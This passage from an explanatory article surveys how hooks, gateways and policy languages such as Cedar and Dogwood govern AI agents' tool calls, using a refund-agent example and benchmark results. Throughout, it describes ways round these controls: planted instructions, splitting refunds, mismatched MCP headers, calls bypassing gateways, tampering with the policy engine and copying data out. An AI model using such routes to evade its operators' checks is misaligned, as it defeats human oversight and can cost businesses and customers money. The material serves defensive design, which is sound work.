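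Whether an agent can tamper with the hook depends largely on its tools. An agent that can only look up customers, issue refunds and send emails cannot edit the hook, but one with a tool that runs code or writes files where the framework runs might be able to. *Agent OS Policy Engine* warns that a compromised agent in the same process as the engine could alter the data the engine uses to make its decision. Where security matters most, the draft recommends running the engine in a separate process or signing the data.

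The developer can always change the hook, and doing so may take little effort. Anthropic's framework reads a project's permission rules from a settings file by default, but if a developer specifies which sources to load and leaves out that file, its deny rules no longer apply. This can happen by accident. Because a hook is part of the program, it is not the monitor Anderson wanted, which the people writing the programs could not get around.

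The third condition requires a mechanism small enough to test completely. A 20-line function that compares an amount with 100 is small enough, but whether it runs depends on the six steps around it, the permission mode and the version of the framework. GCOS III failed for much the same reason, because its hardware check was sound but a very large operating system controlled when it was suspended.

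### What a common specification solves

Microsoft concedes part of this criticism and offers ACS as the answer. It argues that hooks have the right design but each works in only one framework. A company that uses four frameworks has to write the refund limit four times, probably with small differences, and its security team has no single place to read or change it. With ACS, the team writes one manifest and one set of rules. Microsoft's example loads the same files in a Python program and a Node program, and both block the same email. Its test suite also checks that the .NET and Rust versions return identical verdicts for the same snapshots.

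This would let a large retailer's security team own the rule while the product teams own their agents, and changing the threshold from 100 to 80 dollars would take one edit. Denial on error would also work the same way in every framework.

Speed is not a major obstacle either. Microsoft measured less than 0.1 milliseconds to evaluate the toolkit's rules, and a single agent in a single process has no other overhead. When several agents communicate over a network, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed exchange, mostly from signature checks and network delays. A classifier, a judge model or a human approver would add much more time.

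But ACS depends on the host to call it at the right moment, supply an accurate snapshot and enforce its verdict. ACS also connects to frameworks through their existing extension points, so it doesn't by itself cover a tool that runs on OpenAI's servers and bypasses OpenAI's own tool checks. If one of the retailer's teams writes its own agent loop and never calls ACS, the manifest has no effect on that team's agent.

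The network company Aviatrix, which tested ACS before its public release, makes this objection in *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification*. It argues that no framework can guarantee that every agent in a company loads and obeys its policy, so enforcement has to happen on the network, which all the agents' traffic must pass through. Aviatrix sells network enforcement and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is right that a check the retailer's developers can leave out needs a second check somewhere they don't control.

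## Gateways between the agent and its tools

With a gateway, the retailer's agent sends refund requests to a separate service instead of directly to the payment system. If the gateway rejects a $400 refund, the payment system never receives the request.

Moving the check out of the agent's process solves some of the problems with hooks. An agent that can write files on its own machine cannot edit a rule stored on another machine. Like Microsoft's ACS, a gateway also lets the retailer's security team apply one limit to agents built with different frameworks.

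The gateway has less context than a hook because it receives only the call and whatever the agent's software sends with it. It can block a 400-dollar refund that exceeds a 100-dollar limit, but a 99-dollar refund for a 60-dollar kettle would pass unless someone supplies the kettle's price.

### One refund through Amazon's gateway

AWS's gateway belongs to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The policy checks became generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's own example happens to be a refund of 450 dollars. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway handles it:

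1. **The request arrives.** The agent's software sends the tool's name, the order number and the amount, together with an access token, a credential from the company's login system that identifies the caller.
2. **The gateway reads the identity.** It takes the caller's identifier, username and role from the token. AWS rejects callers without a valid token before it evaluates any policy, as AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains.
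3. **The gateway puts a question to the policy engine.** The question has four parts: who is calling, which tool, through which gateway, and with what arguments.
4. **The policy engine decides.** It applies rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. In the example, one rule lets the user "refund-agent" issue refunds below 500 dollars, so this refund passes.
5. **The gateway forwards or refuses the call.** If the engine allows the call, the gateway runs the tool and returns the result. Otherwise the agent gets an error message.

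The engine would refuse the same call under the retailer's 100-dollar limit. The model might then propose four refunds of 100 dollars each, and a rule that checks each call separately would allow all four. AWS also offers rules that take earlier calls into account, but they require the agent's software to send a session identifier with every request.

In step 3, the username comes from the login system and the model cannot change it, but the amount comes from the model, which may have got it wrong or taken it from a planted instruction.

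Once the retailer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. This default helps with two mistakes that can defeat a hook. If a developer adds a second refund tool, "goodwill payment", the gateway blocks it until someone writes a rule permitting it, unless an existing rule already permits every tool. If a programmer renames the "amount" field, a rule that permits refunds up to 100 dollars no longer matches, so legitimate refunds stop. This inconveniences customers, but the retailer will soon hear about it and does not pay out money by mistake.

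The default has two gaps. The first is LOG_ONLY mode, in which the gateway evaluates and records each decision without enforcing it. This helps when testing a new rule, but an auditor who finds the right rule in the policy engine still has to check whether the mode enforces it.

The second limit is that the gateway's policies apply only to tools. An MCP server can also offer resources (data for the agent to read) and prompts (ready-made instructions), and AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the gateway always allows requests for both. If the retailer published customer records as resources, its policies would not stop the agent from reading another customer's record. The policies would cover the same records if the agent had to use a look-up tool to read them.

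### Hiding tools from the model

Before an agent calls a tool through the gateway, its software normally requests a list of the available tools, which the framework adds to the model's context. AWS's gateway has no arguments to check at this stage, so it leaves out only the tools that its policies would refuse whatever the arguments were. For example, it leaves out a payroll tool that no rule permits. It keeps the refund tool because the policies permit some refunds, so the model can still propose a refund of 400 dollars and be refused.

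A model might still try to call a tool that has been hidden from it, because it could guess an obvious name or read the name in a line planted in a complaint. AWS's argument that hiding tools removes a whole class of risk, since a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, is therefore a little too strong. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that calls to a hidden tool still need a check if the tool remains callable. AWS's gateway does check them, so hiding tools is an extra layer of protection there, but a product that only hid tools would be much weaker.

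A shorter tool list may also make an agent harder to attack. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways, including Amazon's, on 524 tasks and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Four gateways gave the model the full list, while three let it search for tools as needed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested, the full-list gateways had no overall advantage on ordinary tasks. Indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often with the search gateways, almost entirely because attacks planted in tools failed more often.

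This supports filtering only indirectly, because the experiment varied how the model found tools, not which tools it was allowed to use. If the retailer's policies permit a malicious tool, AWS's filter will leave it in the list.

A tool list filtered for one caller must also not reach another. Since July 2026, MCP has required servers to mark each tool list as public or private to indicate whether systems between the server and client may store a copy and share it with other callers. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, warns that if a server wrongly marks a customer-specific list as public, other customers may receive it. A tampered tool description in a public list could reach every client until the stored copy expires.

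### Google's gateway in two directions

Google's Agent Gateway can stand on either side of the agent. In client-to-agent mode it checks requests on their way to the agent, such as the customer's complaint. In agent-to-anywhere mode it checks what the agent sends out, such as the refund call. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* lists different controls for each direction:

| Governance layer | Client to agent | Agent to anywhere |
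|---|---|---|
| Identity | The client's identity or the user's credentials | The agent's own identity |
| Registry of approved tools, servers and agents | Not available | Records the destinations |
| Access policies | Not available | Decide which destinations the agent may reach |
| Model Armor, a content filter | Optional; scans for prompt injection and harmful content | Scans tool data and agent responses for prompt injection and data leaks |
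| Semantic governance, plain-language rules that a judge model applies | Optional; not together with Model Armor on one gateway | Checks tool calls and other agent actions |

Suppose the complaint contains a planted line stating that a manager has approved a 400-dollar refund. On the way in, Model Armor may recognise the line as prompt injection. If it doesn't, the outbound gateway gets another chance when the agent calls the refund tool:

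1. The gateway intercepts the call and identifies the agent.
2. It checks whether an access policy lets this agent reach the refund tool's server, and looks up the server in the registry. If no policy grants access, it refuses the call.
3. It runs any further checks the retailer has set up, such as Model Armor, a plain-language rule or the retailer's own authorisation service.
4. It forwards the call if all the checks pass.

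The default block therefore applies only to outbound traffic. The access policies can also restrict individual tools, because the gateway can read MCP requests. These policies would let the refund agent use the refund tool, so the 100-dollar limit has to come from step 3. The retailer could write the limit in plain language and rely on a model to apply it, or connect an authorisation service that compares the refund amount with the limit.

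Google's outbound gateway covers more kinds of traffic than AWS's tool policies because it handles all HTTP traffic, but it reads tool names only from MCP requests. It also governs only agents on two Google services, and one of them, Gemini Enterprise, supports only the outbound direction. If the retailer runs its agent on its own server, the gateway does not intercept the agent's outgoing calls.

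A gateway can fail open just as a hook can. In Google's tutorial for a mortgage agent, *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the sample settings put the access check in dry-run mode and make both it and Model Armor fail open, with a one-second time limit. These settings keep a demonstration running, but a retailer that copied them would let refunds through whenever the checks were down.

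### Tool names in the request headers

An HTTP request has a body, which carries the content, and headers, which are short labels in front of it. Until recently, every MCP request over HTTP went to the same address with the same kind of headers, whether it listed tools or moved money, and the tool's name was inside the body. Specialised gateways read the body to find the name, but many of the load balancers and rate limiters that companies already own could not, as the security company Tigera points out in *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*.

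The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 requires clients to copy two facts into the headers. Mcp-Method states the kind of operation, and Mcp-Name states which tool the client wants to call. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) prescribes, the kettle refund would look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
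Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_number": "12345",
      "amount_cents": 6000
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "RetailerAgent",
        "version": "1.0.0"
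      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Ordinary network equipment can now count refund calls, limit them to ten a minute, or block them from the retailer's test machines, all without reading the body of each call.

If the headers could differ from the body, a client could write "look_up_customer" in the header, pass a rule that blocks refunds, and ask for a refund in the body. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020.

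The protection depends on that server and on the version of the protocol. Older versions of MCP did not require the comparison, so a client that uses one could send misleading headers that nobody checks. Under the specification's guidance, equipment that enforces policy on these headers should reject requests that use those versions. Tigera recommends using the headers to refuse calls early but reading the body before allowing a sensitive call. This seems right, because nothing is lost by refusing a call whose header names a forbidden tool, but permission to move money shouldn't depend on a comparison that another machine is supposed to make later.

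The two headers also contain little information about the call. A refund of 60 dollars and one of 6,000 have the same method and tool name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives an example from cloud computing, where a tool that sets how many copies of a program run can shut the program down if the argument is zero. Checking the tool's name against a list of permitted tools would not prevent this.

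A tool's author can also have selected arguments copied into headers. The rules permit text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so a refund amount could be copied in cents but not as a decimal. The Model Context Protocol project's proposal for these headers warns against treating copied values as trusted input for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen them. It also advises against copying personal data, which would then be visible to every device along the way and in every log. Encoding can also make a rule silently fail to match. Körbächer gives the example of a rule about the region São Paulo, which fails if the equipment does not decode the accented letter.

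Headers don't include the purpose of a call, so a refund for a broken kettle looks the same at the network level as one caused by a planted instruction. Reading the request body may not help either.

### Calls that bypass the gateway

AWS describes its gateway as "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but the same post limits enforcement to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. Every guarantee in this section depends on that condition. An agent may have several other ways to act:

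- **Local tools.** A framework can start an MCP server as another program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly, so the call never crosses the network. The framework can also run a refund function in the retailer's own code.
- **Direct API calls.** An agent that runs code can contact the payment system itself if it finds the password.
- **Browser sessions.** An agent that operates a browser can log in to the payment company's website and click the refund button. A gateway for MCP calls receives nothing. Google's gateway could check the destination if the traffic passed through it, but there would be no tool name to read.
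- **Delayed work.** An agent can schedule a program to run at night, long after the gateway approved the call that created it.
- **Tools called from the model provider's servers.** These calls pass through the retailer's gateway only if the retailer gives the provider the gateway's address instead of the tool's.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. A plain gateway is certain to check only one path, calls to tool servers over HTTP. If the company also routes calls to local tool servers through the gateway, the gateway checks three. Whether it checks a few others depends on the set-up, for example on whether a tool that calls a second tool does so through the gateway.

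These figures count kinds of action, not how often agents use them. The refund agent has three tools and cannot run code, so a gateway in front of those tools could cover all its tool calls. A coding agent with a command line would use many of the other paths every day. The researchers also ran agents and compared the gateway's records with the activity recorded by the operating system, but these runs covered only four of the 15 paths. They assessed the other 11 by analysing how each path works.

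Local tools are common. In August 2025, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 339 of 341 MCP clients could connect to local servers in this way, while only 95 supported the current HTTP method. The 2026 revision may have changed that balance, but WorkOS's *The tools that caught shadow IT can't see MCP sprawl* (2026) still describes most MCP servers as local processes. WorkOS also cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which companies actively monitored 52% of their agents on average. The share of agents with a gateway in front of all their tools is probably lower, because monitoring an agent requires less than routing its calls through a gateway. WorkOS and Gravitee both sell products in this area.

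Tools also need protection from callers that skip the gateway. Google's mortgage tutorial gives its tool servers public addresses by default, and a private network is optional. Anyone who knows such an address can try to contact the tool directly, so the tool needs its own check of who is calling. A company can close both gaps with network rules that let the agent reach only the gateway and let the tools accept calls only from the gateway.

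Without such rules, the gateway's records are incomplete too. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes mandatory routing from best-effort routing. If the retailer's network forces every refund call through the gateway, a day with no refunds in the gateway's records means the agent made none. If routing is only best effort, the agent may have issued refunds some other way, and the retailer has to check the payment system.

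## Written rules for single actions and for sequences of actions

Gateways and hooks apply rules that someone must write in a form software can evaluate. This is easy for "no refund above 100 dollars without a manager" but much harder for "never leak a customer's data", because a leak usually takes several actions, and the agent may need permission for each of them.

### A refund rule in Cedar

Amazon's gateway uses Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation, meaning the question of who may do what. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes the form of a Cedar rule. It starts with an effect, which is either permit or forbid. A scope then names the callers, actions and resources that the rule covers, and optional conditions narrow it further. The retailer's refund limit could look like this:

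```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, and `context.input` holds the tool call's arguments. The amount is in cents, so 10,000 means $100.

Because the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, this one rule is enough to stop a 400-dollar refund.

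Forbid rules override permits, so they are useful for exceptions. In one of AWS's examples, a forbid rule blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order. If the kettle was ordered four months ago, a 60-dollar refund matches both the permit and the forbid rule, and the engine denies it regardless of which rule is listed first.

One matching permit, however, is enough to allow an action. If a colleague later adds a permit for refunds up to 500 dollars, the 100-dollar rule no longer caps refunds. If that limit must always hold, there should also be a rule that forbids refunds above 100 dollars. It also helps to keep the limit in the permit, because a forbid rule blocks nothing if it stops matching, for instance after a programmer renames the amount field.

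### Finding mistakes before the agent runs

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. This limits what a rule can express but lets software translate the rules into mathematical formulas and prove statements about every possible request, whereas testing covers only a few.

AWS checks new rules in two stages. A validator first compares them with a schema, a list of the available tools and their arguments that AWS generates from the MCP tool descriptions. It rejects a rule about a tool or argument that doesn't exist. A program called Cedar Analysis then looks for logical errors. AWS gives these examples:

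- **A rule that never applies.** A permit requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. The writer meant "or", and the rule allows nothing.
- **A rule that always applies.** A discount rule covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order.
- **Rules that cancel out.** One rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers. Gold customers get no refunds under 500 dollars at all.
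- **A change with the opposite effect.** A discount rule excludes limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition, so that the exclusion now applies only above 200 items. The rule is longer and looks stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount.

The last kind of mistake is probably the most useful to catch, because people change rules often and a reviewer can easily misread the change. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists decidable policy comparison as one reason NVIDIA adopted Cedar for OpenShell, its software for running agents in a sandbox. "Decidable" means that an algorithm can always determine whether the new rules allow more than the old ones.

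Checking also matters because people increasingly have models write the rules. AWS lets administrators describe a rule in ordinary language, which a model then translates into Cedar. AWS uses the errors that the analysis finds to correct the translation. In December 2026, AWS went further with Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break company rules, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

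But the analysis can't check whether a rule matches what the retailer wanted, so a person still has to read it. If someone types an extra zero and permits refunds up to 1,000 dollars, the rule is still consistent and passes.

### Facts the model cannot change

A rule can combine facts from different kinds of sources. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed token and the number of items comes from the model's tool call.

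The login system issues the token and signs it cryptographically. If anyone changes "Gold" to "Platinum" on the way, the signature no longer matches and the gateway rejects the token. The retailer can therefore trust the tier as much as it trusts its login system. It can't trust the number of items in the same way, because a rule can reject values outside a permitted range but will pass a false value inside it.

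Rule writers can easily overlook that the model supplies a tool call's arguments. AWS's own 90-day rule takes the order date from those arguments. If the model supplies last week's date for a two-year-old order, the forbid rule doesn't match and the refund goes through. The refund tool could prevent this by looking up the date itself. A rule could also compare the date with the one the order database returned earlier, but that requires a memory of earlier calls, which Cedar doesn't have.

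### Harmless steps that add up to a leak

Cedar's engine evaluates each request without regard to what happened before, a property that *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls "stateless by design". If the retailer's agent looks up a customer's record and then emails it to a stranger, the engine permits both steps because the agent needs both tools for its job.

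Tighter limits on a tool's arguments don't always help. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to refund whoever sent money last week. Nobody can write the right recipient and amount into a rule in advance, because the agent learns them only by reading the transaction history, but a rule that allows payments to any recipient also permits theft.

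### Scoring a whole execution path

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general way to describe rules that depend on earlier steps. They treat each rule as a function that the engine evaluates before every action:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1`

- `A` is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- `P` is the execution path so far.
- `s*` is the action the agent proposes.
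- `Σ` is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done.

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can later repeat the calculation and confirm the decision.

Simple access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. The Cedar rule above also uses the amount, but it still does not use `P`.

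One proposed rule addresses leaks by giving each data source a sensitivity level. It scores any message to an outsider by dividing the highest level the agent has read so far by the maximum level. If customer records have level 4 out of 5, every email to an outsider after the agent reads them scores 0.8. This could work well for an agent that writes internal reports. But the retailer's agent emails customers all day, so its confirmation for the kettle would score the same 0.8 as a leak to a stranger.

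The shared record `Σ` is necessary when two agents break a rule together. For example, a bank may separate its advisers from its traders. If the advisers' agent has read about a pending deal and asks the traders' agent for help, neither agent's path alone contains the whole violation.

The engine then combines the scores of all rules for the proposed action:

`v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)`

The symbol ∏ means the engine multiplies the terms for all the rules. If one rule returns 0.2 and another 0.1, the combined score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. The engine compares this score with thresholds that the organisation sets, then either lets the action pass, pauses it (for example to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task.

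Many small scores can combine into a large one. If twenty rules each give an action a score of 0.03, the combined score is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46. An engine that blocks everything above 0.4 would stop this action, although each score on its own implies that the action is 97% safe. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend running new rules in a mode that only records their scores before enforcing them.

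The formula is also accurate only if the rules fail independently, which is unlikely when all twenty apply to the same email. The real probability of a violation may be 0.03 if the same suspicious address triggers all twenty rules, and it is 0.60 if no two of them can be broken at once.

A more basic problem is that nobody has calibrated the scores. A score of 0.7 should mean that about 70% of the actions that receive it are violations, and checking this would require a large set of human-labelled execution paths. Kyvvu, where two of the paper's three authors work, has built an engine on this design that treats the scores only as indicators of severity. The paper explains well what a rule may depend on, but it reports no experiments, its fractional scores are not yet very useful, and most of its example rules return only 0 or 1.

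### Dogwood: rules that refer to earlier actions

Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar for rules about sequences of actions. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and Dogwood adds conditions that refer to the session's history. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the history contains three kinds of event: a request when the engine authorises a call, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when the engine denies the call or the tool fails.

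AWS's examples include a bank agent that may transfer money only to an account it has looked up within the past hour. The retailer could use the same pattern. Suppose its look-up tool returns the order number and the price:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"look_up_customer"::response{
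      eventResource: resource,
      output.order_number: context.input.order_number,
      output.price_cents: context.input.amount_cents
    }
}
when { context.input.amount_cents <= 10000 };
```

The engine now permits a refund only if the database returned the same order and the same amount within the past hour. A 99-dollar refund for a 60-dollar kettle fails, even though it is below the limit. The model still writes the arguments, but they have to match data it did not write. The retailer must also delete its old permit, which would otherwise keep allowing any refund up to 100 dollars. Because the amounts have to be equal, this version rules out partial refunds.

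A similar rule could let the agent email only addresses that a look-up has returned. That would stop the leak to a stranger, but the agent could still send one customer's record to another if it had looked up both in the same session, because the rule checks only the address.

#### Three transfers at once

A rule that works for sequential tool calls may fail when an agent makes several calls at the same time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* repeats AWS's example of a 5,000-dollar cap on transfers. An agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars each, and all three requests reach the policy engine before any transfer has finished.

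| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Rule that counts responses | Total of requested transfers | Rule that counts requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | Allows | $2,000 | Allows |
| 2 | $0 | Allows | $4,000 | Allows |
| 3 | $0 | Allows | $6,000 | Denies |

The rule that counts responses differs by only one word from the rule that counts requests, but under it 6,000 dollars leave the account. If the rule counts requests, a transfer the bank later rejects still uses up part of the cap, which is a smaller drawback.

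One of AWS's other examples seems to have the same weakness. It limits an approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval. If the agent sends two transfers at once, neither has completed, so both could use the same approval. AWS advises developers to finish each action before starting one that depends on it, but that leaves the timing to the agent's software.

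*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a more reliable method. Its engine records a reservation before it lets a tool run, and the reservation counts against the limit immediately. If the outcome remains unknown, the reservation stays, so the engine would block a repeat of a refund whose confirmation was lost in a crash.

#### What the extra power costs

Rules that depend on past events lose much of what made Cedar attractive. Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work for temporal conditions, so a rule set that contains them can't be checked for contradictions or over-broad permits. InfoQ reports that AWS built a separate language for this reason. Evaluation can also take longer as the history grows, and the decisions are only as reliable as the recorded events.

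Sankar and colleagues partly got around this with Lean, a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer checks. They proved that their engine permits a call exactly when the history satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules express what the company wants. Their rules for three customer-service settings took 583 lines of Lean, which a model drafted and they corrected by hand. Retailers' compliance departments could probably read a Cedar rule, but few could check those 583 lines.

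#### Following the data instead of the actions

History rules are also awkward when an agent can copy data. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the engine has to allow the first and deny the second. A history rule could forbid all uploads after the agent has touched the inventory, but that would also block harmless ones. An agent could get around a narrower rule by copying the file once more.

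Tether attaches a label to each file instead. When the agent copies the inventory, every copy keeps the label "sensitive". Tether first runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system to see what it does, and keeps the result only if the rules permit it. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether acts as if data moved from the first to the second, so it sometimes blocks a harmless action.

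In tests of one set of rules on two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow. It also excludes runs that involve systems Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases. The second exclusion is a serious limitation for an agent like the retailer's, which works almost entirely through a customer database and an email tool.

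### Who keeps the history

MCP has had no sessions of its own since its July 2026 revision, so something outside the protocol has to determine which calls belong together. In Amazon's service, the policy engine stores the events, but the caller chooses the session identifier, as AWS's *Temporal policies* explains. A gateway with temporal rules rejects any request without this identifier.

A caller who picks a new session identifier starts with an empty history, so AWS warns that a limit on calls per session is not a security control against a determined caller. If the retailer starts a new session for each chat, even a customer with no technical skill could collect five times the limit by opening five chats. The retailer could tie the identifier to the customer's login and keep it away from the model. But a temporal condition can look back at most 24 hours, so a monthly limit on refunds needs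 a running total somewhere else, most naturally in the payment system.

AWS also ends active sessions when the rules change, because the recorded history no longer fits the new rules. The next request in an ended session fails with an error, and the replacement session starts with no history. If the retailer adds or updates a temporal rule at noon, every session total goes back to zero.

### Preventing an action and making sure one happens

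Fred Schneider, a computer scientist, proved in 2000 that a monitor of this kind, which watches a program step by step and can only halt it, can't enforce every requirement, however good its rules and records are. It can enforce only safety properties, which state that something never happens, and not liveness properties, which state that something eventually happens.

"The agent never refunds more than 100 dollars without approval" is a safety property, so the monitor can step in at the moment the agent is about to break it. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property. The monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken it, because the refund may still come later, and halting the agent would prevent that refund.

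A deadline helps software detect the failure. If the retailer promises a refund within 24 hours, software can tell when the time has run out. But blocking an action at that point doesn't pay the customer, so other software or a person has to make the payment.

The rules a monitor can enforce thus depend on what it can do. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study monitors that can cause actions as well as suppress them. *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule language for agents, offers a simple version of this. Each rule names a trigger, a check and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the model examine its own action, or carry out a different action. The retailer's software could send an overdue confirmation email in this way. Most gateways only allow or deny actions, and AWS still lists liveness among its future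 plans for Dogwood.

Attackers can use this gap. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a planted instruction may persuade an agent to stop working. The agent then makes no forbidden call for the rules to block.

### How well written rules work in tests

Researchers usually test rules on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. *Progent* (2025) tested rules that limit both tools and their arguments, and found them better than filtering the list of tools. A filter either removes a tool that the task needs or leaves it open to any misuse. *Bounded Agents* (2026) ran Progent's software alongside its own system and measured an average difference of 1.6 percentage points in Progent's favour, within the two-point margin it had set in advance for treating the systems as equivalent.

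Such results are harder to interpret with newer models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on the banking tasks, and none of the 20 attacks succeeded against either model, even without a defence. The rules therefore could not reduce the number of successful attacks, but they blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The sample is small, but new recipients are common in real banking.

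Tiffany and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent completely, then checking whether the rules still permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This test is stricter and more useful for judging the rules, because the result does not depend on how easily the model is manipulated. Their system, Sapien, has a model write new rules for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions. That model does not receive the emails or web pages in which an attacker could plant instructions, unless the user has asked the agent to follow a particular page.

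Sankar and colleagues instead wrote fixed rules for each setting and ran five models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, their rules let the agent read data but permitted almost no changes.

| System and test | Attacks that succeed without rules | Attacks that succeed with rules | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiffany and colleagues, AgentDojo | 100%, by assumption | 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer completed out of 97 |
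| Tiffany and colleagues, Toolathlon (longer tasks) | 100%, by assumption | 35% | Success rate within 4% of the unrestricted agent |
| Sankar and colleagues, DTap, direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% | Success falls from 53.1% to 12.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues, telecom part of DTap | 55.1% | 2.4% | About 75% with or without rules |
| *aiAuthZ*, AgentDojo banking | 0% | 0% | Success falls from 100% to 80% |

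The DTap rows show why attack rate alone is a poor measure. Rules that permit almost no changes stop most attacks, but they also stop most of the work. Telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need to change anything, was the only domain in which this protection did not reduce the work completed.

On Toolathlon, the attackers' goals involve the same tools that the task needs. A list of permitted tools let 68% of these attacks through, about twice as many as Sapien's rules about sequences and arguments did. On AgentDojo, where tasks are short, the list let through 13–17%, depending on the model, and the gap was smaller. Rules about sequences therefore help most on long tasks.

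Customer service is closer to the retailer's situation. On τ²-bench, which simulates customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company, agents without rules made at least 33 calls that the rules of Sankar and colleagues forbid. With the rules in force, none went through, because the engine blocks exactly those calls. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without rules, 68.9% when the engine refused calls without giving a reason, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and added a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance. Agents given the rule and a hint also made fewer repeated attempts than those given no reason, with 719 blocked calls instead of 983.

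Checking Sapien's fixed conditions takes less than a millisecond per call, but writing new rules for every task is slow. On Toolathlon, writing the rules took 148 seconds on average, and the whole task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Sapien also assumes that the user's request is legitimate, which would be a problem for the retailer because the agent's users are customers. A customer who asked for 400 dollars might well get rules that permit a 400-dollar refund. Fixed rules are faster and better suited to an agent with a single job.

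Benchmarks can overcount or undercount successful attacks. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, compared the attack successes AgentDojo reported with the calls that had run. With one model, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of the Slack attacks as successful, although no malicious call had passed the checks. In the banking tasks it reported no successful attacks, yet some planted instructions had diverted payments to recipients the user already knew. The rules permitted those recipients, and AgentDojo didn't measure this kind of harm.

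Most of the attacks that remain involve content that a rule can't evaluate. In Sapien's tests, more than 80% of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of a text, usually one that the agent wrote, such as a file that turns a job applicant's rejection into a strong recommendation. The agent calls the right tool in the right order, with a permitted file name. Replies to the user are even harder to control with rules because they don't go through a tool. In the customer-service and travel parts of DTap, attacks in which the reply caused the harm succeeded 41.0% of the time without rules and 30.2% of the time with them.

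## Decisions left to a judge model or a human

Some of the retailer's requirements, such as "Pay a refund only if the customer describes a fault", depend on what a text means or on why the agent is acting. A Cedar rule can compare the amount with 100 dollars, but it can't check whether the customer is describing a broken kettle or one they no longer like. For such requirements, platforms either have a second language model, called a judge model, read the proposed action and return a verdict, or hold the action until a person decides.

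### Google's judge for tool calls

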